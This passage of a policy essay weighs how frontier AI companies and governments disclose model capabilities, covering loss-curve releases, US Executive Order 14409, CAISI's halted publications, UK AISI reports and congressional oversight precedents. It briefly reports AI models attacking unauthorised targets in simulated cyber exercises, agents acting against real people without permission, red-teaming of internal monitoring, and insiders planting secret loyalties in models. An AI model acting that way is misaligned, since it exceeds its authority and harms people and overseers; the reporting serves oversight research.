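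| Governance | Banned uses; rules for staff; behaviours that the company watches for and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are | Which employees have access; details of audits |

The right-hand column contains suggestions. Charnock and colleagues leave companies to decide what to publish until the risks of publishing are better understood.

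Charnock and colleagues give three reasons for wanting the information. First, outsiders could spot dangers earlier. For instance, a shift of computing power towards internal models may mean that the company is automating its research. Second, companies would behave better. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, although he had far more than a written report to work with. Third, disclosures leave a record that people can check later claims against, which Charnock and colleagues think would increase trust. The first reason is the most important for protecting against a coup, and greater trust in a company does not by itself make the public safer from its chief executive.

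Because answering everything would be costly, they would start with four questions that they consider cheap and useful:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

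This selection suits their main concern, AI that misbehaves. For someone worried about a power grab, the most useful question in the table is who has access, and it isn't among the four. The question about human review is also relevant to that worry, because an insider has a better chance of slipping a secret loyalty into the next model if nobody checks most of the changes. The regulators that Charnock and colleagues name, California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office, both belong to the executive, so the confidential details would not reach a legislature unless somebody passed them on.

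### Kokotajlo's shorter list

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo asks for only three things: a public table of the company's best internal score on every measure of interest, monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers, and a published safety case. The table would disclose much more about capabilities than the few benchmarks Charnock and colleagues would accept, and it would let anyone see how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

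He asks companies to disclose almost nothing about how their models are used. In a footnote, he lists decisions that a small group of leaders would face, including whether to track "who is doing what with the models", but he does not require companies to publish what they find. Under his plan, the public could know exactly how capable a model was but not how it was being used, even if, for example, the chief executive was using a thousand copies to plan his political career.

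The outside researchers would partly make up for this. They would use the models themselves, so they might discover abilities that no benchmark covers, and strategic skill is a likely example. But Kokotajlo wants them to look for flaws and study how to make AI trustworthy, and they would not see how other people use the models. The safety case resembles Forethought's risk assessment, but it would cover coups only if companies had to include them among the dangers.

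### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that releasing these figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Researchers calculate loss by showing a model text it has not seen and recording the probability *p* it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A loss of 0.9 means a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2.

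*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which was left out of the fit.

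Outsiders learned several things from OpenAI's loss figures that they could not have learned by using its products. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as evidence from a closed company that pretraining was still improving. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from later stages of training. The figures also confirmed that the company had an internal model with a lower loss than anything it had released.

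But the record does not show why loss started to fall faster. AI may have been speeding up its own development, which legislators would badly want to know. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had instead failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Both explanations fit the curve. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know how much computing power went into each model and have some measure of how much of the research AI had done. The change might also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, since OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small.

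Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. The same post quotes Pachocki's forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A senator who read this would know that something important was coming, but not whether it would affect defense, public health or the economy.

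### Anthropic's reply

Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind" and explained what loss leaves out. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. The pretrained model's loss doesn't reflect this later training.

Models with roughly the same loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. Recipients should therefore treat a low loss as a warning, without taking reassurance from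 a high one.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much capability progress loss doesn't show, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the overall trend (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which he isn't sure of, a loss curve would not show about half of their progress.

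The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks into one number, using a method from exam scoring that accounts for how hard each benchmark is. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the scores, though they did learn the order of the models and the rough distance between them.

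Faisal also reports that Kaplan would combine a capability score of this kind with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is accelerating research. The combination would be far more useful to a legislature than loss alone. A single overall score is good for measuring how far internal models are ahead of public ones, but bad for judging what a plotter could do, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in hacking ability.

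OpenAI's openness encouraged Anthropic's, which supports the case for voluntary disclosure. But both companies were debating how to slow AI development, and they chose data that suited that debate. A loss curve doesn't show who was using the internal models or what they were doing.

### How far ahead a delay puts insiders

If a measure of capability doubles every *T* months and the public learns of each result *D* months late, insiders are ahead by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*). The table gives this factor for an assumed doubling time of three months and for the two doubling times of METR's time horizons.

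| Delay | Doubling every 3 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 8 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

If time horizons double every three months, Kokotajlo's guess of a three-to-nine-month gap would put insiders ahead by a factor of 2 to 8. The six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement would give a factor of 1.4. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic for one measure at a time. Having eight times the time horizon does not make a model eight times as good at hacking or its owner eight times as likely to succeed in a coup.

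Information also keeps ageing after it arrives. If a company reports every three months and takes a month to prepare each report, the information is one month old on arrival and four months old just before the next report. With a three-month doubling time, the insiders' lead would grow from a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, then return to 1.3 when the next report arrived.

Outsiders who know the trend can allow for a delay by extrapolating, as long as the trend holds. When it doesn't, their estimates can be far off. An analyst who knew all of OpenAI's figures up to February 2026 and expected loss to keep falling at 0.022 a year would have predicted a fall of about 0.017 by November. At the rate Cotra and Denain found, the actual fall would have been about 0.117. A delay does the most harm when development suddenly speeds up, which is also when one company is most likely to pull away from the rest.

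### What should trigger a disclosure

A model's release is the easiest disclosure trigger to enforce, because it is public and companies already publish system cards at that point. But it comes too late, since insiders may already have had the model for months. A company that never releases its strongest model would also never have to report it. Anthropic, for example, had no plans to release Model 2.

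A trigger during training gives the most warning, but at that stage there is little to report beyond forecasts. The threshold is also hard to choose. A rule could apply to any model whose training takes more than 10^26 calculations, but Anthropic revealed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) saw this as very bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, though another commenter replied that the strongest models could be exceptions. A threshold based on loss would have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Training is therefore a reasonable time for a short notice that a large project has started, but not for the main report.

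The start of internal use is the best of the three times to disclose, because the company has a model to test and its period of exclusive access is just beginning. Stix and colleagues want a system card before internal use starts. Charnock and colleagues want a report whenever the company's use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If companies also had to wait before using a new model for AI research, as Anthropic's chief executive has suggested, recipients would have time to read the report before the model started speeding up the development of its successor.

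Companies keep training and updating models while staff use them, so there may be no obvious first day of use. Charnock and colleagues take up a suggestion by Delaney and co-authors that a company should report again when something invalidates its earlier argument that the model was safe to use, and in more detail after a bigger jump in capability. This saves work, but the company decides whether the argument still holds. Kokotajlo's trigger is a set score on particular benchmarks, which leaves less to the company's judgment. However, he doesn't specify the benchmarks or scores, and a company could put off running the test. The 90-day limit is a useful backstop if a company wrongly decides that its argument still holds or delays the test.

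A trigger based on test scores would still miss cuts in the number of people who can use a model, which matter a great deal for coups. A company could reduce the number of people allowed to use its best model from two thousand to ten without changing the model or its benchmark scores. Any rule about significant changes should cover such cuts in access.

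## Disclosure to the executive alone: the United States in 2026

The 2025 proposals would have sent capability information to several kinds of recipients. In the United States, however, whatever companies did not publish went mostly to the executive. Officials created this arrangement through voluntary agreements, an executive order and decisions about what to withhold, without Congress passing a law to establish it.

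### Testing agreements and published results

In August 2024 the unit that later became CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so officials could see dangerous abilities more clearly than any customer could. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

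The public saw few of the results on American models, even before anyone told CAISI to stop publishing them. Late in 2024 the American unit and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which AISI lists among its work. The later model evaluations in NIST's list are mainly of Chinese systems, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never provided for public transparency, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

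### The June instruction to stop publishing

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put a new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. The instruction came amid fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and working with other agencies, so the pause withheld information only from people outside the executive.

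The halt was not complete. On July 17 CAISI released findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed six days later. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the assessment did not name the American models. Readers therefore could not learn from it which American company had the strongest hacking model. The assessments of Chinese models had also become less informative, according to the Democratic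 congressman Ro Khanna (2026), who asked the Commerce Secretary in August why they no longer covered propaganda.

Fear of misuse doesn't explain this pattern very well. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an attacker could act at once on a report that it hacks about as well as Opus 4.6 and that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. A score for an unreleased American model would be less useful to an attacker, who couldn't run it. Perhaps officials reasoned that attackers would soon learn about GLM-5.2 anyway and that defenders needed a warning. But for anyone worried about a power grab in the United States, the missing American results matter most.

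### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, and it was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models gives the leading roles to the Secretaries of the Treasury, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Homeland Security. They had 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for working with developers. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

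The testing process is classified and covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order gives no figure for the threshold, which is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed it or whether the NSA has moved it.

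Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that was mediocre at hacking but extraordinarily good at persuasion or AI research would not qualify. The order creates a process for only one of the five capabilities that Forethought lists as most useful in a coup. Officials may still learn about other abilities, since CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period is counted back from this release to selected companies, which comes before the public release that press reports usually cite. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days and stay within the framework.

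The timing doesn't cover the case of most concern in the 2025 proposals, a model that a company intends to keep for its own use, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Such a model has no release date from which to count back 30 days. A developer may still volunteer one, as some evidently did for CAISI, but the order doesn't say when.

Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let those who protect critical infrastructure find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But this also gives the executive a say in which companies get a powerful capability first, and the order sets no criteria beyond secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity. A government could use that influence to favour friendly companies, although nobody has shown that this one has.

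The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Such restrictions protect a company's secrets and could also stop officials from misusing a model. The order leaves the wording to the framework and doesn't say whether an official who has seen a worrying result may tell a congressional committee.

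The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer can legally refuse to take part and release its model anyway. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. In practice, companies have reasons to cooperate, because they know the executive has other ways to stop a model. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes that episode and the government's close work with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6.

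No provision of the order requires a report to Congress. The table shows who would receive what.

| Recipient | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| The NSA and other agencies involved | Classified test results; access to covered models for up to 30 days |
| AI developers and researchers | Test assessments "as appropriate"; for developers, a part in choosing trusted partners |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models |
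| State and local authorities, hospitals, banks and utilities | Cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate" |
| Congress, the courts and the public | No results and no reports |

Congress keeps its general power to ask questions, but it would have to know what to ask. The order also includes a standard clause saying that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a citizen or company could not sue under it to obtain the results.

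Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. It directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". With the two documents, the president set out to increase both what the executive knew about frontier models and how much it used them. Broad availability is safer than reserving a model for a few people around the president because more officials could notice misuse, though all of them would still work for the executive.

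### A framework that only participants may read

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

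On August 4, White House staff went through the framework's text with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that there was no plan to release it and that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished.

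Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people briefed at the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop*. They said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would conduct the review, so no single office would control it.

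These are sensible precautions. If a junior official tried to copy a model or use it for a private purpose, the logs might reveal it. The precautions would be less effective against someone senior enough to decide who reads the logs, and it isn't clear from the leaks who that is.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. This saves testers from testing versions that will change, but by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. The executive also has no guaranteed view of the strongest internal models, so it may know less about them than its position suggests.

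Criticism came from groups that seldom agree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reports. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained of a "hidden, black-boxed" framework that would not reveal the criteria, the companies covered or the trusted partners. *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, an article on the site of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, added that the leaked parts did not seem to address many of the main safety concerns. The critics had to rely on leaks too, so they can't be sure what the framework omits, but their objection to its secrecy doesn't depend on its contents.

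### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI had little chance to defend its independence because it kept losing its directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. The unit was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI.

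Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It is to carry out a voluntary accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. If that happens, companies would write some of the rules, the president's appointees would oversee them, and Congress would have no formal role.

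News broke on October 12 that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and to Cairncross, who had helped stop the unit's publications. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, adds that six months earlier the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit.

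The Associated Press then reported on November 8 that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. In the same story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke writes that the unit had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. By early December, neither the White House nor CAISSI appears to have announced any change.

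An informal reporting line is harder to oversee than a formal one. When a law or published order changes who an agency reports to, legislators can see who is responsible for its findings. If staff start answering to someone else without one, a committee may question the unit's official head and miss the person who decides what happens to its results.

### The case for keeping the results close

A detailed report on offensive tests could help attackers learn which model is best at finding a certain kind of flaw, or which setup brings out abilities that ordinary users don't see. If officials published the test problems, developers could train their models on them, and later scores would mean little. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to hand over versions without safeguards, because rivals are less likely to learn from the results.

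These are good reasons to protect the tasks, the methods and any unrepaired flaws. They are weaker reasons to withhold a summary finding, such as whether a named model can complete a simulated attack without help, and weaker still to withhold a framework that the government doesn't treat as classified. Under its new name, CAISSI has a mandate to lead "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its work is presumably less sensitive than the NSA's, so a blanket halt seems broader than the danger requires.

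The argument for moving CAISI closer to the president is that it would have more influence there. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the unit's leaders closer to those making decisions on AI. The June export controls offer some support for this argument. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes that decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went off the market, but its findings apparently had little effect. They might have had more if its experts had worked in the White House.

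CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, ABC News reports, and some people hope that closeness to Trump will bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. That hope is plausible, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, because Congress sets the budget. A House bill that a committee considered in June would have raised the unit's funding to $20 million and given it a basis in law without moving it to the White House.

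Critics fear that CAISSI's findings could be "altered or muted" in deference to the tech industry. This is still a prediction, since nobody has produced a finding that officials changed. But the unit no longer publishes its assessments, which would make any alteration hard to detect, because outside researchers can't rerun a test to check a score that never leaves the executive.

### What the British institute publishes

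British practice is the best evidence on whether publishing the results of hacking tests is too dangerous. Britain's AISI, like CAISI, is part of the executive, and it has no direct regulatory powers. It tests many of the same American models and publishes results that identify them by name.

AISI released its own findings on Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed Washington, within about two weeks of Anthropic's announcement in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement at carrying out multi-step simulated attacks. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed a few weeks later.

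AISI has also published results unfavourable to a developer. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it tested whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to attack during a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated the environment, so no real systems were at risk, and the testers switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked unauthorised targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. AISI released a technical report alongside the findings.

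AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The designers had deliberately left no way in, so a model had to discover a weakness itself. Both Astra models succeeded with their cyber safeguards disabled. Legislators need this kind of fact, and an attacker could not learn from it how to break into anything.

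AISI also disclosed a failure of its own. During a routine test, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI published an incident report and, in October, an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

AISI's closeness to the head of government has not stopped it from publishing. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer, and its interim director used to work for GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. So moving CAISSI's leaders into the White House need not stop the unit from publishing. Their freedom to publish a finding that embarrasses the president or a favoured company matters more than where they work. AISI depends on companies for early access and chooses what to release, so its record doesn't prove that it publishes everything important. A later government could also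 stop it from publishing.

As a result, a member of Congress who wants to know how well the newest American models can hack will learn more from a British ministry than from the American government's published reports. The British information limits the harm done by the American halt, but Congress shouldn't have to depend on a foreign government's choices for information about American companies.

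### How far this resembles the 2025 worry

Forethought wanted legislators from every major party to be informed, in case the president was the danger, but the American arrangement leaves them out. Every official with a leading role under the order answers to the president, and the other main recipients are companies that have reason to stay on good terms with him.

It also partly fits Kokotajlo's prediction that developers would turn to the White House and that the two would then share a secret, since the largest companies commented on rules that Congress could not read. But the secret is smaller than the one he imagined. Anthropic had publicly disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking ability two months before the order, and the public knew that stronger models existed. According to Gizmodo, the administration had also already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to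 let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A developer in open conflict with the executive is unlikely to conspire with it, though the dispute also shows how hard the executive can press a company that limits how its models are used.

There is no public evidence that anyone in the government has used test results to gain power, whether by spying on opponents, influencing an election or escaping congressional control. The June export controls come closest to a display of power, since they let the executive decide who could use two frontier models. But the government acted openly enough for journalists to report it, and Anthropic's models returned to the market. It is also normal for a government to press a company to improve its security.

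The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the people best placed to find it don't receive the results or see the access logs. Even someone who trusts this president should be uneasy about the arrangement, since his successor will inherit it. Because Congress already isn't told, a president who wanted to misuse the arrangement would not need to hide anything new from it.

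## Informing legislatures

Executive Order 14409 requires no reports to Congress, so members who wanted to know in 2026 what frontier models could do had to ask the executive branch or the developers. What they learned depended on how willing those sources were to answer. A legal duty to inform Congress would change that, but its usefulness would depend heavily on which members received the information and what they could do with it.

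### What a legislature can do with the information

The simplest step is a hearing, in which a committee questions officials or company executives in public or in private. If a witness refuses to attend or to hand over documents, the committee can issue a subpoena, which makes the request legally binding. The executive branch has less reason than companies to fear a subpoena, because Congress usually relies on the Justice Department to prosecute people who defy one, and the department answers to the president. Congress can go to court instead, but this can take long enough for a frontier model to become several generations out of date. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

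Congress can also refuse to fund an agency, or forbid it to spend money on a particular use of AI. This works well against the executive but poorly against a developer funded by sales and private investment. To restrain a developer, Congress would normally have to pass a law. The president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

Forethought wants the informed legislators to include several people from every major party, arguing that more people could then notice a danger and intervene. The structure of Congress adds a more specific reason. In each house, the majority party chairs the committees and controls most hearings and subpoenas. If the president belongs to that party, its members may not want to investigate him, and an opposition that does want an investigation can do little except write letters and talk to journalists. Informing only one side would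 leave out either the people with the power to act or the people most likely to demand action. One member from each party would also be too few, because a single person can be busy, frightened or mistaken about what a technical briefing meant.

### Four ways to tell Congress

| Channel | Who hears | What a member can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open hearing | Everyone | Repeat it, campaign on it and use it to argue for a law |
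| Classified committee briefing | One committee and its cleared staff | Question officials, press for a subpoena and change budgets, but not discuss the details in public |
| Briefing for eight leaders | The leaders of both parties in each house and of the two intelligence committees | Object in private, often without help from staff |
| Standing legal duty | A committee, without having to ask | Everything a briefed committee can do, and accuse officials of breaking the law if they report late |

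An open hearing gives members the most freedom, but witnesses will not describe unrepaired flaws or trade secrets there. A classified briefing can go into more detail. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. Colleagues could still punish a member who did the same with the results of a secret AI test. The Senate Intelligence Committee can use a more orderly process. It can vote to publish secret information, and if the president objects in writing, the full Senate can decide whether to publish it.

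The National Security Act allows a president, in extraordinary circumstances, to limit notice of a covert action (an operation abroad that the government does not acknowledge) to eight congressional leaders. After 2001 the Bush administration also briefed only a very small group on a different matter, the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans' communications. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter about the programme. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult staff or counsel, and so felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter and said nothing in public until the press revealed the programme in 2005. A leader briefed this way about a secret AI model would be in much the same position.

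The Act also gives the president a standing duty to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that are still being planned. Agencies may take account of the need to protect sensitive sources and methods, and the committees have no veto. The duty could already apply to some frontier AI testing, because the NSA's director decides which models the executive order covers. But officials could argue that testing a company's product is not an intelligence activity. The duty also applies only to the government, so it would not require a developer to report a model it had never shared with the executive branch.

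Congress had used the same words in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian commission to run the nuclear programme and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine members from each house, with at most five of each nine from the same party. It could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts, and it received all bills on atomic energy. A member who heard something worrying could therefore question the officials responsible, have an expert check their answers, and help write a law.

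The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the best American model for informing a legislature about a dangerous technology, but it has two weaknesses as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the nuclear programme, so it knew nearly everything worth reporting to the committee, whereas the government's AI testers know only what private developers show them. The committee also grew close to the programme it oversaw. By the 1970s critics regarded it as a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

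### Whether the Manhattan Project was secret from Congress

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo writes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project kept it secret from Congress. The record supports this for Congress as a whole, but a few congressional leaders knew.

The War Department first paid for the atomic bomb with money Congress had approved for other purposes, but by 1944 it wanted dedicated funding. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked a handful of congressional leaders for help. He brought General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, to the House meeting, where Marshall's reputation made a strong impression. One senator learned of the Senate meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to tell his staff where he was going. In the end, seven or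 eight legislators knew the secret. The bill included $800 million for the project, labeled "expediting production", and Stimson's side asked the leaders to discourage questions about it. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no sign that anyone had asked about it.

Other members knew that something large was going on. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, explains in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House appropriations subcommittee in secret sessions. Two weeks before writing the memorandum, he had told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several questions. With 120,000 people working at the sites, members were also hearing rumours of waste from constituents.

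Albert Engel, a Republican on one of the subcommittees, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson met him and two colleagues, told them that he did not know the nature of the project, and listed the eminent people who supported it. He advised Stimson to give Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which Patterson thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". The department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit one of the sites. Truman learned what the site was for when he became president. According to Statecraft, Engel and a few others finally saw the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Roosevelt's death.

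Patterson's careful handling of Engel fits Kokotajlo's point that the project's leaders feared for their funding. But the few legislators who learned the secret supported the project, and nobody can know how the rest would have voted.

The leaders who knew about the project lacked the knowledge to judge it. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, had not heard of Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime science, until Bush came to the meeting, and Senator Elmer Thomas had never heard of fission. They had to rely on the standing of the people making the request. Once they had agreed, their job was to keep their colleagues from finding out. When Rayburn saw one of the briefed congressmen looking guilty beside a reporter, he took the reporter aside and persuaded him not to publish.

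Informing the leaders therefore gave the executive allies in Congress without giving Congress any real oversight. Kokotajlo fears a similar outcome if a president learned an AI company's secret. Wartime secrecy about the bomb was well justified, and Stimson was not plotting against Congress, but a president who was plotting against it could use the same method. He could brief eight leaders about a secret AI project and truthfully claim that he had informed Congress, while the other 527 members knew nothing.

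### What members asked the executive in 2026

Members of both parties objected to the new secrecy around AI testing. On June 26, after news that CAISI had to stop publishing, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI keep working and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued mainly that publishing findings openly helps American researchers and companies, and warns buyers about insecure Chinese models.

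Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand sent nine questions to six senior officials in a letter dated August 3 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards the government used to restrict a model, which laws it relied on, which officials decided, and how a company could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued on constitutional grounds that, because Congress had delegated the power to impose export controls, the executive should keep Congress informed about how it used that power against Anthropic.

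One of the five was Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). That position makes him one of the eight leaders a president would brief on the most secret matters. He still signed a public letter asking who was making the decisions, so either he had not learned enough through private channels or he wanted an answer he could repeat publicly.

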